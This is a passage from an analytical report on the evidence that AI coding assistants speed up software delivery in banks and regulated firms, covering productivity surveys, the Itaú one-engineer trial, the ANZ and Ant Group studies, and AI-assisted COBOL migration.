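Results from the DORA research programme's surveys moved in the same direction. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to a summary on the personal site andygauge. The loss of stability was the more serious result, since 1.5% is three changes a year for a team that finishes 200. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with slightly higher throughput but still with lower stability. The programme's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget he was not surprised that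 throughput improved first, because teams feel pressure to go faster and attend to stability later.

These are only associations, so faster teams may have taken up AI sooner. The 2025 report's backers include Google and Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, according to DORA's *Sponsors*.

DX's results have gone out of date quickly. *New data* compared more than 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. AI use rose by 65%, but the median company's pull request throughput rose by only 7.76%, and most companies gained between 5% and 15%. In *AI and engineering velocity*, Noda presented that range as what the current tools deliver. DX's later July report put the median at 1.94 pull requests per engineer per week, up 37% from 1.42 a year earlier. Most of the rise came in the last two quarters, when the share of code written by AI went from 24% to 52%.

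Part of the jump may come from differences in the companies sampled. DX also weights pull requests by complexity, which is a sensible way to stop people gaming the count, but the measure could rise if AI writes longer code to do the same job. This is a real possibility because the size of pull requests nearly doubled during the year.

Before the target, developers at the customer-support company were already opening about five pull requests a week, more than three times DX's median. The two measures differ, but a gap that large suggests that the company's process was much faster than most firms' even before it had AI.

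There is little evidence that better models caused the upturn. Hao He and colleagues looked for extra gains among AI users after each of three major model releases and found none that were statistically significant. The test was weak because few people were still working without AI by then, and it could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. They did find that output rose with accumulated use. A bank that buys the latest tools but gives its staff little time to use them may therefore see much smaller gains.

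### What developers report and what the logs record

Many of the larger claims about AI rely on people's own estimates of how much time they save. The programmers in METR's study expected AI to make them 24% faster. After finishing their tasks, they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. People judge their own speed badly, perhaps because typing less makes them feel they are doing less work.

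Surveys of time saved also give conflicting results. Atlassian found in October 2026 that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week had dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI. DX, which Atlassian agreed to buy in 2025, found the opposite trend, with time savings rising among every group of users.

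If 68% of developers were saving at least ten hours a week in 2025, as Atlassian's survey suggested, the average saving would have been at least 6.8 hours. DX's average in early 2026 was 3.9 hours. Either the two companies surveyed very different people or the answers are too rough to compare. Atlassian's figure may have fallen partly because developers who have used the tools for two years forget how long the work used to take, and so underestimate the saving.

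Logs are more reliable than memory, but comparing different people's logs can mislead. DX's *AI assisted engineering Q4 impact report* covered more than 51,000 developers and found that daily AI users merged about 60% more pull requests than non-users, 2.3 a week against 1.4. Most of that gap may reflect which people choose to use AI every day, since early adopters at the customer-support company were already far more productive before they had the tools. That would explain why DX saw a gain of only 8% when it followed whole companies over time.

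Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its own engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% productivity boost, according to O'Reilly. These engineers know the product unusually well and work for the company that sells it, so a bank should not expect the same gain.

Surveys and logs are more convincing when they agree. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, that teams were under pressure from reviews. Developers told DX that reviews had become slower, and the customer-support company's records also show slower reviews. However, Rafe Colburn, Etsy's product and technology chief, said on a panel quoted by DX that a review delay that was tolerable when writing a change took two days feels unbearable when writing it takes ten minutes. Some of the reported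 pressure may therefore be impatience with a queue that has not grown.

### A few teams account for much of the gain

Averages can rise even when most teams get no faster. In the first quarter of 2026, CircleCI's top 5% of teams ran builds on their main branch eight times as often as the median team. That ratio rose to nine in the second quarter, according to CircleCI (2026), and to 10.4 by August.

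In a hypothetical group of twenty teams, nineteen each have 1.7 runs a day on their main branch and one has 13.6. If the fast team rises to 17.7 and the others do not change, total activity grows by about 9% but the median stays at 1.7. A company that reports the total and one that reports the median would then publish opposite conclusions about whether activity had grown.

McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* reports a similar split among individuals. In its survey from the second quarter of 2026, about 80% of software engineers reported an average gain of around 3%, while the top 20% averaged 55%. The overall average is about 13%, but almost no engineers reported a gain near that. McKinsey advises companies on closing this gap, so it has an interest in the gap looking large. DX's earlier study found a milder split among companies, with a mean gain of 13.1%, well above the median, and a gain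 of about 44% at the 90th percentile.

DX estimates that coding takes about 16% of a developer's day, so a developer who finished all of it instantly could produce at most 19% more (1/0.84 ≈ 1.19). To reach 44%, those leading companies must have used AI for the work that fills the other 84%, such as debugging, testing and reading unfamiliar code, or reorganised that work.

A typical firm can therefore learn little about its own prospects from the companies that appear at conferences. It can learn more from how those companies work, although the fastest teams may owe their gains to advantages they already had. The leading teams in CircleCI's data started far ahead of the median, and a team with thorough automated tests can safely accept more AI-written code than one that checks by hand.

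### Large firms and regulated industries

In DX's July report, firms with fewer than 100 engineers merged about 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, against 1.2 at firms with 750 or more. Over the year, the rate rose 40% at technology companies, from 1.5 to 2.1, and 24% at companies in traditional industries such as retail and manufacturing, from 0.97 to 1.2. Financial services had the lowest throughput of any industry, which Reock attributes to compliance requirements.

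Low throughput is a poor measure of what AI has done for banks, since they were probably slow before they bought the tools. Testing the claim about regulation would require knowing whether banks gained less than software firms from the same amount of AI use, and DX's comparison of industries doesn't separate those gains from differences in starting points. Financial firms also report the highest software quality of any industry, with scores of roughly 77% to 81%. That fits the argument that slower checks improve quality, but developers at cautious firms may simply think well of their own work.

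DX's healthcare customers had the highest throughput of any industry, which counts against the view that regulation determines how fast companies deliver. Many of them may be young firms that make booking or record-keeping software and have little in common with a drug maker, but they show that a regulated field does not have to be slow.

In the DORA research programme's 2025 survey, teams gained from AI if their systems were loosely coupled, meaning that they could change one without changing or retesting the others. Teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes saw "little or no benefit", according to Google Cloud. The invented bank has both problems, while a young healthcare company may have neither. Because the survey grouped the two problems together, it doesn't show whether a bank should spend money first on its systems or on its approvals.

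## What studies inside banks and other regulated firms found

A study inside a bank could show which steps delay software if it recorded both how much programmers produced and how long their changes took to reach customers. Hardly any do. The one that comes closest is *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment with a one-engineer team at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. Three of its five authors work for the bank.

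### One engineer and four AI agents

The project was a digital signature platform for people who don't have an account with Itaú. The bank had planned for four engineers to work on it for six three-week work periods, called sprints. Instead, one engineer with more than eight years' experience, four of them at Itaú, did the work in three sprints in August and September 2025.

Four AI agents filled the other roles. One turned product ideas into requirements. Another read all nine of the project's code repositories and wrote detailed specifications. A third wrote the business rules, and the engineer reviewed each piece of its output. The fourth worked alone on routine code, such as connections between systems. The bank's release software blocked any feature that failed a security or accessibility check or whose tests covered less than 90% of the code.

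The engineer still needed other people to get anything released. An accessibility specialist signed off each feature, and a human reviewer tested the finished software before approving it for production.

The project delivered five features, made up of 25 user stories (small pieces of functionality). The bank's delivery platform recorded the figures below. An AI tool assigns the complexity points based on each story's description.

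| | Sprint 1 | Sprint 2 | Sprint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User stories finished | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Complexity points finished | 79 | 377 | 434 |
| Points per engineer-hour | 0.59 | 2.79 | 3.21 |
| Releases to production | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Lead time (days) | 15 | 20 | 18 |

Output per hour rose 5.4 times between the first sprint and the third, while lead time went up slightly.

### Why both sides can claim the result

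The lead times offer some support for the view that approvals determine how fast software is delivered. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute them to fixed windows for acceptance testing, accessibility sign-offs and handoffs to other groups, which faster coding does not shorten.

People who expect firms to reorganise can cite this project, which took nine weeks instead of the planned eighteen. The researchers attribute most of the saving to removing handoffs within the team, and less of it to faster coding. In an ordinary team, a question about architecture or testing waits until the right colleague is free. On this project, the engineer asked an agent and got answers in minutes instead of days.

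Both readings can be right, because a project can get shorter while the lead time of each story stays the same. Suppose each of the 25 stories takes 18 days from start to release. If the team starts a new story every 4.5 days, the last one begins on day 108 and the project ends on day 126, after eighteen weeks. If it starts one about every 1.9 days, the last begins on day 45 and the project ends on day 63, after nine weeks. As Little's law implies, the faster team has twice as many stories under way at once, on average. Customers waiting for a whole new product get it much sooner, but those waiting for one small change, such as the invented bank's payment field, wait as long as before.

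The study gives no lead time for the earlier four-person team, so nobody can tell how much the new arrangement saved. The handoffs inside the team disappeared before the first sprint began, so the 15-day figure already reflects any time this saved. Lead time could have fallen from 40 days to 15, or not at all. The study also doesn't specify when it starts counting lead time, or how much of the 15 to 20 days was waiting. A three-week sprint is 15 working days or 21 calendar days, so the team's planning cycle may explain part of the figure.

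The findings also offer some support for controls. People found only one defect after the automated checks, an accessibility bug, and they found it during manual sign-off, one of the steps the researchers blame for the flat lead time.

It is less clear what the agents replaced. Vilas Boas and colleagues list architecture reviews and security validations among the waits that got shorter. The bank lost no safeguard if an agent replaced a colleague's advice, but if it replaced an independent security engineer's approval, the project went faster partly because the bank checked less. The researchers say that extra people remain valuable where a failure would do wide damage and regulation or risk management requires independent review.

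### Figures that do not agree

The 5.4-fold rise depends on measuring output in complexity points. The number of finished stories rose from seven a sprint to nine, or 29%. The first sprint was mostly spent creating repositories and infrastructure, which earn few points or none, while later sprints had more user interface work, which the scoring tool rates generously. Between the second and third sprints, when the work was more similar, points per hour rose by only 15%. Vilas Boas and colleagues acknowledge that the changing mix of tasks explains part of the increase.

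The time saved also depends on the comparison. The one-engineer project took nine weeks, half the planned eighteen. But the team had previously delivered four to five features in four sprints, and at that rate five features would have taken four or five sprints. Compared with that pace, the project took 25% to 40% less time.

The figures for effort differ more. The paper reports that effort per complexity point fell from 8.93 hours on the team's earlier projects to 2.2 hours, which it calls a 51% reduction, but the correct figure is 75%. The sprint records show 0.46 hours per point.

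| Comparison | Before | One-engineer project | Fall in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated in the paper | – | – | 51% |
| Hours per point, as compared with past projects | 8.93 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Engineer-weeks, planned against actual | 72 | 9 | 87.5% |
| Hours per point, with the sprint records | 8.93 | 0.46 | 95% |

The researchers ask readers not to reconcile the two measures of hours per point, because they answer different questions. But the figure of 2.2 hours per point cannot be correct on the project's own point scale. At that rate, its 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours, or about 218 hours a week for nine weeks, and a week has 168 hours. The sprint records show an average of 2.20 points per hour, or roughly 0.46 hours per point, so somebody may have copied the number and inverted its unit.

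The older figure of 8.93 hours per point is also hard to reconcile with the bank's plan. At that rate, four engineers working forty hours a week would have needed almost a year to finish 890 points, but the bank planned for eighteen weeks. Points in this project were probably not equivalent to points in earlier ones. Comparing engineer-weeks avoids points altogether, but the comparison is only valid if the original plan was realistic.

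The engineer also co-wrote the paper, and so had a reason to want the project to succeed and control over much of what the researchers observed. The team chose its measures before the work began and managers reviewed the figures, but no outsider audited them. A single project with an unusually experienced engineer is also weak evidence of how an average team would perform. The researchers regard the one-engineer team as a test of the limits. They would prefer two engineers and a part-time product strategist, partly because work that depends on one engineer could stop when that person is absent.

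The AI models dated from the summer of 2025, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what the same arrangement could achieve now. That is reasonable for the engineer's output, but better models would not by themselves move an acceptance window earlier.

### ANZ Bank and Ant Group in 2023

Two older experiments at financial firms had many more participants but measured only the coding step. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, at an Australian bank with about 5,000 engineers. Over 100 engineers took part in June and July 2023.

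In the last two weeks the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and gave everyone six short Python puzzles a week. One group could use Copilot in the first of those weeks and the other group in the second, so each engineer worked both with and without it. Participants timed themselves. Puzzles took an average of 30.98 minutes without Copilot and 17.86 minutes with it, a 42% reduction.

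The code written with Copilot also had fewer bugs, though the puzzles were so short that few bugs were likely with or without it. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about security because their scanner found almost no vulnerabilities.

The bank's results rest on only 172 answers, after the researchers removed duplicates and 22 puzzles that participants could not solve. The statistical test on time used matched results from 22 people. The bank's researchers argued that any errors participants made in timing themselves would affect both groups equally. METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them casts doubt on that argument.

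Even at face value, a saving of that size would bring the invented bank's payment field forward by little more than a day.

Results were more mixed when ANZ gave the tool to about 3,000 engineers. According to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*, chief technology officer Tim Hogarth, a co-author of the trial, said some engineers used it heavily while many others had not made it a habit. A few specialist teams got little from it, and the bank did not know whether the cause was the tool, the team or the type of problem. Hogarth also said ANZ had not settled on a way to measure the tool's "collective value" across the bank.

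The other experiment took place at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. It is described in *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In September 2023 Ant Group gave its own coding assistant, CodeFuse, to 335 programmers in two departments. The researchers compared changes in their output with changes in the output of 884 programmers elsewhere in the company who did not know about the tool, matching people with similar experience and past output.

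The programmers with CodeFuse wrote 55% more lines of code. Accepted AI-written lines accounted for only 11 to 18 percentage points of this, and the researchers suggest that the rest came from time the tool saved. The gain was 67% among programmers with a year or less of experience. Among more senior staff it was too small to distinguish from chance, apparently because they asked the tool for help much less often, though they accepted a similar share of its suggestions.

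One sentence in the study appears to swap the labels of the two groups, so that the programmers without the tool seem to have gained. The study also reports differences in logarithms as percentages, which understates large changes. A gap of 0.53 in logarithms means about 70% more code, rather than 53%. A bigger problem is that the tool went to two whole departments. If either had a big project due that autumn, its programmers would have written more code anyway, and matching individuals would not fully remove that effect.

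Lines of code are also a poor measure of finished work, especially when a tool can generate them easily. The experiment ended after twelve weeks, too soon to show whether Ant Group's customers received more new features.

### Public-sector trials

Government departments often have similar approvals and old systems, though they are not regulated enterprises in the sense used here. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covered more than 50 public bodies between November 2024 and February 2025. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 56 minutes a day, including 24 on writing code or analysis, 21 on reviewing it and 10 on learning.

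Saving 56 minutes a day would be about an eighth of a standard working day. But only 424 people answered the main survey, while staff had activated nearly 1,300 licences, and people who had stopped using the tools were probably less likely to reply. The trial also had no comparison group. Participants accepted about 16% of the lines Copilot suggested, and only 39% of users said they had committed code suggested by an assistant. People can save time with code they don't keep, for instance by using it as an example, but that saving seems high given those figures.

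*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) used logs to compare 25 Copilot users with 14 non-users in the technology division of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency. The logs covered two years, including time before and after the tool arrived. The users committed code more than twice as often as the non-users, but they had already done so before they had Copilot.

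After the agency introduced the tool, its users' weekly additions rose from about 188 lines of code to 200, and their number of commits did not change by a statistically significant amount. Even so, most users felt slightly more productive. Those who felt the biggest improvement were not clearly the ones whose commits had risen most.

With only 39 developers, the study could have missed a modest gain, and the Copilot of 2023 and 2024 was far weaker than today's agents. Commit counts also don't capture some benefits, such as understanding unfamiliar code faster. Still, the British and Norwegian results are compatible, because an engineer can save an hour a day and spend it on meetings, documentation or more careful work without changing the code or the release dates. Reock warns DX's customers that saved hours are worth nothing to the company if engineers spend them in extra meetings.

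### Cars, aircraft and health care

Evidence from other regulated industries mostly concerns checking and paperwork. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a pilot at the car-parts maker AUMOVIO, whose programmers write code that a car's safety depends on. The coding assistant's most popular function was checking code against requirements. Developers used it on their own code as well as on the AI's output, which they did not fully trust. This supports the idea that regulated firms may gain more from AI that helps with verification than from AI that writes code faster. However, the paper reports on usage and preferences, so it doesn't show whether the checks got code into production sooner.

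In aerospace, *CertiA360* (2025) presents a tool that automates the documentation required under DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft. The tool could shorten a slow step, but its developers were still testing it on real projects when they published. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) uses focus groups with engineers who build software into physical products, and notes a lack of empirical accounts of how people in such settings adapt to generative AI.

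At TATA 1mg, an Indian health-care company, the delay was in code review. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) found that a pull request waited an average of 73 hours before anyone picked it up, and review then took another 82. The company built an AI review assistant to shorten these times. The figures predate the assistant, but they measure waiting time, which most studies of coding assistants do not.

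Insurers, drug makers and medical-device firms seem to have published no comparable measurements. Their firms may well have collected some and kept them private.

### What banks count when they describe their own gains

Banks' own statements mostly concern how many people use the tools and how much time they save. ANZ advertised time savings of up to 55% on certain programming tasks, while its own trial found an average of 42%. It also reported that 3,200 of its engineers had Copilot and more than half of them used it for suggestions in December. Engineers can use the tools and save time on programming tasks without customers seeing any difference.

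BNY, a large American bank, is a customer of DX, which measures developer productivity, so the bank probably has the data to tell whether its releases have sped up.

The table sorts the measurements from financial, public and health organisations by what they count.

| Source | Organisation | What it measures | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | ANZ Bank | Minutes per puzzle, self-timed | Time saved |
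| ANZ | ANZ Bank | Engineers using the tool | Usage |
| Government Digital Service | UK public bodies | Minutes saved per day, self-estimated | Time saved |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Ant Group | Lines of code | Coding activity |
| Stray and colleagues | NAV | Commits and lines of code | Coding activity |
| Khare and colleagues | TATA 1mg | Hours a pull request waits and spends in review | One part of lead time |
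| Vilas Boas and colleagues | Itaú | Releases and lead time, start not stated | Delivery |

Only the Itaú study measures delivery to production, and it covers one engineer for nine weeks. The wider research rarely measures delivery either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine timed tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Only three of the 14 took place in enterprises. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys and found that most looked at immediate productivity or single tasks and neglected effects on the organisation.

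There is too little direct evidence to show that regulated firms gain less from coding assistants than software firms do, or that approvals are the reason. Banks could supply much of the missing evidence from records they already keep, since tickets, pull requests and release logs are usually dated. A bank could use them to work out how long changes of similar size took from request to release before and after its programmers had AI, and how much of that time each step took.

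## Whether AI shortens work on legacy systems

In the invented bank, testing and the wait for a release weekend took up five of the nineteen weeks spent on the payment field, mostly because of the mainframe. AI can help staff either modify the old system or replace it. Modifying it with AI might save a few days per change, but staff would still have to use the shared test environment and wait for the monthly release. Replacing it could remove both constraints, but such projects take years, so the benefit depends on how much of that time AI can save.

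### Why old systems are slow to change

Suppose a bank's interest program dates from 1985. One programmer later gave staff accounts a higher rate, and another added accounts from a merger, with interest calculated on a 360-day year. Nobody updated the manual, so the code is the only complete record of the rules. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes this as typical of systems written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The programmers who wrote these systems have retired, and few universities teach the language.

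The interest program also writes a file that the statement, tax and ledger programs read. These programs find each item by its position in the record, so adding a field can mean changing and retesting all of them. Ordinary code analysis often misses these links because they run through shared files.

The program runs once a night, after the day's payments. A tester who finds a mistake may have to wait until the next night to try a correction. The program has few automated tests because experienced staff used to check the results by eye, and few of them remain. It also shares records with other programs, so their teams have to release changes together and wait until the slowest team is ready.

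AI helps most directly with the shortage of experts. Thomas (2026) reports in *Lost in Translation* that the National Organization for Social Insurance used IBM's assistant to find unneeded COBOL code in about thirty minutes instead of eight hours. Thomas is a senior vice president at IBM, which sells the assistant and the mainframes.

Another approach is to have AI operate the old system through its screens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance off a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. AI could do this copying without a migration, but it could not store a payment's purpose in a record that has no room for it.

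### One line of interest

Suppose the bank pays 3.65% a year on savings, so that a day's interest is exactly one ten-thousandth of the balance. The COBOL might read:

```
01 BALANCE         PIC 9(7)V99.
01 DAILY-INTEREST  PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE DAILY-INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.0365 / 365
```

The PIC clauses set the size of each field. PIC 9(7)V99 means seven digits before the decimal point and two after it. An AI tool can write the same formula in Java in seconds, but the two versions may treat fractions of a penny differently. COBOL cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED. A balance of £1,575 earns £0.1575 a day, which the old program stores as £0.15 and a Java version that rounds to the nearest penny stores as £0.16.

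A tester who tries balances of £1,000, £5,000 and £20,000 gets the same answers from both versions, but the two give different answers for about half of all balances. If the bank has two million savings accounts, the new version overpays about a million of them by a penny every night, or £3.65 million a year.

Somebody also has to decide whether the old answer was right. The code would look the same whether cutting off the fraction followed the account's terms or was an oversight from 1985.

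Trying every possible input is rarely practical. This one line accepts a billion different balances, a thousand interest rates and 366 day counts, so checking every combination at a million a second would take more than eleven years.

### Proving that two programs agree

A program called a solver can compare the original code with its translation by turning both into formulas and searching for any input on which they differ. If it can show that there is none, the formulas are equivalent. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a tax calculation that charges 24% on incomes up to and including 191,950 and 32% on incomes above that. The translation uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". The solver finds that at an income of exactly 191,950, the translation gives a tax of 61,424 instead of 46,068. Tests with typical incomes would miss the error.

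Blain used this method in April 2026 to check translations by the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. On 94 COBOL programs that other people had written, the solver flagged 30 translations as wrong and could not check another 24. Newer models may do better, and some of the 30 errors may have come from the checker rather than the translations.

The checker had faults. In August, Blain took 49 programs for which the tool had proved its own translations correct and ran them with GnuCOBOL, a COBOL compiler. In 24 of them, at least one value came out different. As in the interest example, the main cause was that the solver treated every number as exact and did not account for the digits that COBOL cuts off. It would have approved a new version that kept the whole £0.1575. Blain has a financial interest in the tool, which makes this unfavourable result more believable.

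Blain also tried the tool on 75 realistic programs from two public collections of business software, one from Amazon's cloud business AWS and one from IBM. The tool could not model any of them from start to finish. The programs rely on databases and on CICS, the IBM software that handles transactions on many mainframes.

Better tools may do more, but *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) judged formal proof impractical for this kind of translation. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, and COBOL and Java are very different languages. The paper considers using AI models as judges instead, but notes that they often lack enough knowledge of software such as CICS. For now, a bank has to rely mainly on tests.

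### How an AI-assisted migration works

AI reads the code, maps which programs share data, and drafts the code's rules in plain English. The bank then records what the old system does on real inputs and turns those records into tests. AI translates the code, and the bank runs both versions side by side on the same work until it is satisfied and switches over.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still sets the pace |
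|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Mapping programs, files and shared data | Finding the complete source code |
| Recovering the rules | Drafting each rule and linking it to the code | Experts' time to confirm the rules |
| Writing tests | Turning recorded inputs and outputs into tests | Clearance to use customer records; rare cases |
| Translating | Writing and correcting the new code | Independent approval |
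| Running in parallel | Sorting and explaining differences | Month-end, quarter-end and year-end |
| Switching over | Drafting rehearsal and reversal plans | Board approval and a suitable weekend |

One night's recording gives the bank two million tests of its interest program, and the rounding difference would appear in about half of them. A rarer condition, one that arises once in every ten million account-nights, has an 18% chance of appearing in one night's recording and a more than 99% chance of appearing in a month's. A rule that applies only on 29 February will appear only if the recording covers that date.

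If the bank has kept last year's inputs, it could avoid some of the waiting by replaying them through both versions. The European Commission's rules generally bar identifiable customer data from test systems, so the bank must disguise the records without changing the amounts and dates that the calculation uses. Replaying old inputs also doesn't show how the new system performs under live traffic. At TSB, the data arrived safely, and the failure came from how the data centres were set up.

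Thomas similarly argues that mainframe code in general depends on the machine's databases, security and recovery software, and that translating the code does not move them. Thomas has an interest in keeping customers on mainframes, but TSB's experience suggests that this part of the argument is right.

AWS, which sells migration services, says testing can take up to 70% of a mainframe project's time and budget. If testing did take 70% of the time and AI did everything else instantly, a three-year project would still last more than two years. Large savings therefore depend on AI shortening testing too.

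### What companies report

Morgan Stanley built one of the best-known tools, DevGen.AI, on OpenAI's models and introduced it in January 2025. It turns old code into plain-English specifications, which programmers use to write a new version. *How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems* (Bousquette, 2025) quotes the bank's technology chief as saying that by June the tool had gone through nine million lines and saved 280,000 hours. That saving is about two minutes per line, or less than an hour a week for each of the 15,000 developers that Entrepreneur mentions.

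American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem* reports that the bank had "modernized" roughly 16 million lines of code by February 2026 and that newer models now do part of the translation. Neither fact shows how many old systems the bank has switched off or whether it now releases changes to them sooner.

The consulting firm BCG reports a larger gain on the reading step in *How GenAI Is Rewriting the Rules of Legacy Tech Modernization*. AI agents went through more than three million lines of code in under three days and drafted a register of over 5,000 business rules, an estimated 225 times faster than people could have done it. But experts would still need to check the draft. If each rule took half an hour to confirm, checking 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. This would add to the workload of the few experts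 who were already hard to find.

The gains are smaller for whole projects. In *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, Kalavade says that Fiserv, which supplies technology to banks, finished a mainframe modernisation in 17 months instead of at least 29. Kalavade leads the AWS service involved, and the 29 months is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. Even so, a saving of about 40% is plausible. If tests took 70% of the time, AI could not have saved that much without speeding them up too. The saving is still much less than the tenfold speed-up that an IBM executive suggested in Fortune (2023) was possible.

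Itaú says AI cut the time to migrate its mainframe batch systems by up to 70% and made project delivery up to 3.3 times as fast, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026). These may be the same result stated twice, since cutting the time by 70% makes a job about 3.3 times as fast. Both figures are maximums, so the typical project probably gained less.

In its February 2026 COBOL article, Anthropic promises modernisation in "quarters instead of years" but gives no customer results. IBM's shares fell 13.2% after the article appeared, according to ITPro, and Thomas published IBM's reply the same day. *IBM vs. Anthropic*, a comparison of the two companies' coding tools by the analyst firm Futurum Group, concludes that neither fully meets regulated firms' needs for audit trails and proof that the new system behaves like the old one.

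Cisco, the network equipment maker, has the most ambitious plan. Its president has given one engineer unlimited use of AI, according to a Fortune report quoted in Slashdot's *Cisco Gives Engineer Unlimited AI Tokens To Rewrite Legacy Code* (2026). The aim is for a two-person team to rewrite 98% of the company's legacy code within 24 months, after a four-week trial. Cisco does not need a banking supervisor to accept the new code.

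Reports from other technology companies suggest the last part of such a job is the hardest to automate. According to the software vendor Augment Code, Airbnb's automated migration reached 97% of its files, and engineers finished the remaining hundred or so by hand. At Google, people wrote roughly a quarter of the changes. The vendor adds that people reviewed every batch of changes in both projects and in Amazon's. Amazon's best-known project upgraded programs from older versions of Java to newer ones, a much smaller step than leaving both COBOL and the mainframe at once.

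### When the old program can check the new one

AI does best at this work when it can automatically compare its output with the original and keep correcting its mistakes. Anthropic says its engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The agents produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks for about $165,000.

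Bun had a large set of tests written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Anthropic advises teams without such tests to write them first, then check that the old code passes them and that deliberately broken code fails them.

The new version of Bun passed every existing test before the team merged it, but 19 faults surfaced afterwards, all of which the team fixed. That is a very good result for a developers' tool, but a single rounding error in a bank's interest program might affect a million accounts before anyone noticed. Banks also can't assume that their tests are as thorough as Bun's.

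A bank can still check an AI translation of an old program by running both on the same inputs, wherever it has inputs to use. Calculations such as interest, fees and tax are therefore good candidates for AI translation, especially in overnight batch programs, which read a file and write a file. Programs are harder to check when their results depend on the order in which thousands of transactions arrive, or on how another company's system responds.

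Missing tests do not always rule out a migration either. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) reports that the company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++, although the program had no test suite or central documentation. However, Mistral sells AI models, and a bank's core system is often at least a hundred times the size of this program.

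### Core systems that have switched over

Organisations completed large COBOL migrations before generative AI. According to Fortune, the US Air Force finished a three-year migration in 2018, translating millions of lines into Java for a system that manages equipment and supplies, and saved $25 million a year in computing costs.

Modernising a bank's core system can take years. Itaú decided in 2018 to speed up its modernisation, and its engineers have been redesigning the current-account system since 2019, according to a staff talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. By the time of the 2025 talk, the system had been running on the mainframe for more than fifty years. The bank plans to have all its platforms in the cloud by 2028. The staff attributed much of the effort to keeping balances correct while handling thousands of payments a second, and they hardly mentioned translating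 the old code.

Itaú has already moved a less risky system, the one that produces bank statements. ZenML's summary of the project, *Modernizing Bank Statements with AI-Powered Intelligent Search*, reports 53% faster deployment cycles. This is some of the only evidence that a bank releases software sooner after leaving the mainframe, and it fits the FCA's finding that firms with fewer legacy systems had more successful changes. But it shows the benefit of having migrated, not whether AI made the migration quicker.

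AI clearly speeds up reading and translating old code, and it probably shortens whole migrations by a useful amount, although nearly every figure comes from a seller or from the firm that did the work. It is not yet known whether AI can do the same for a bank's ledger. The most convincing evidence would come from a bank or insurer that used AI to replace such a system, switched off the old one, and published how long the work took, how many incidents followed and how its lead times changed. Itaú and Cisco both have 2028 deadlines.

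## How internal politics and decision rights slow delivery

Even if AI could translate the code of a bank's ledger system in a year, the bank would first have to decide to replace the system, and finance, risk, operations and several business units would all have a say. Staff at large firms tend to call this negotiation "politics". Of the three factors said to determine how fast these companies deliver (approvals, legacy systems and politics), politics is the least measured. Researchers have timed code reviews and counted failed releases, but hardly anyone has timed how long departments take to agree.

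"Politics" is also too vague to test, so the table breaks it into mechanisms that would each show up in records many banks already keep.

| Mechanism | How it slows delivery | What a bank's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven blame | An approver suffers for a failed change but not for a late one | Requests for more tests or paperwork even on low-risk changes |
| Lobbying | Units compete for money and priority | Many staff hours on funding cases; priorities that change after work begins |
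| Several vetoes | Any one of several units can stop a change | Waits that grow with the number of units that must agree |
| Yearly funding | New ideas wait for the next round | Longest waits for ideas that arise just after a round closes |
| Work across teams | A change needs another team, which has its own targets | Finished code waiting for another team's part |

### Why an approver may prefer to wait

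An approver at the invented bank is considering a change that would earn £30,000 a week. The change has a 2% chance of causing an incident that would cost £200,000, and another week of testing would halve that chance. Waiting would reduce the expected loss by £2,000 (1% of £200,000) but cost the bank £30,000 in earnings, so it should release the change now.

The approver, by contrast, expects to lose a £5,000 bonus if the change fails, because people will ask who approved it. Nobody keeps a list of late changes, so the approver loses nothing by delaying a week. If another week of testing lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, waiting is worth only £50 to the approver, but that is enough reason to wait. The same reasoning applies the following week, as long as more testing lowers the risk at all.

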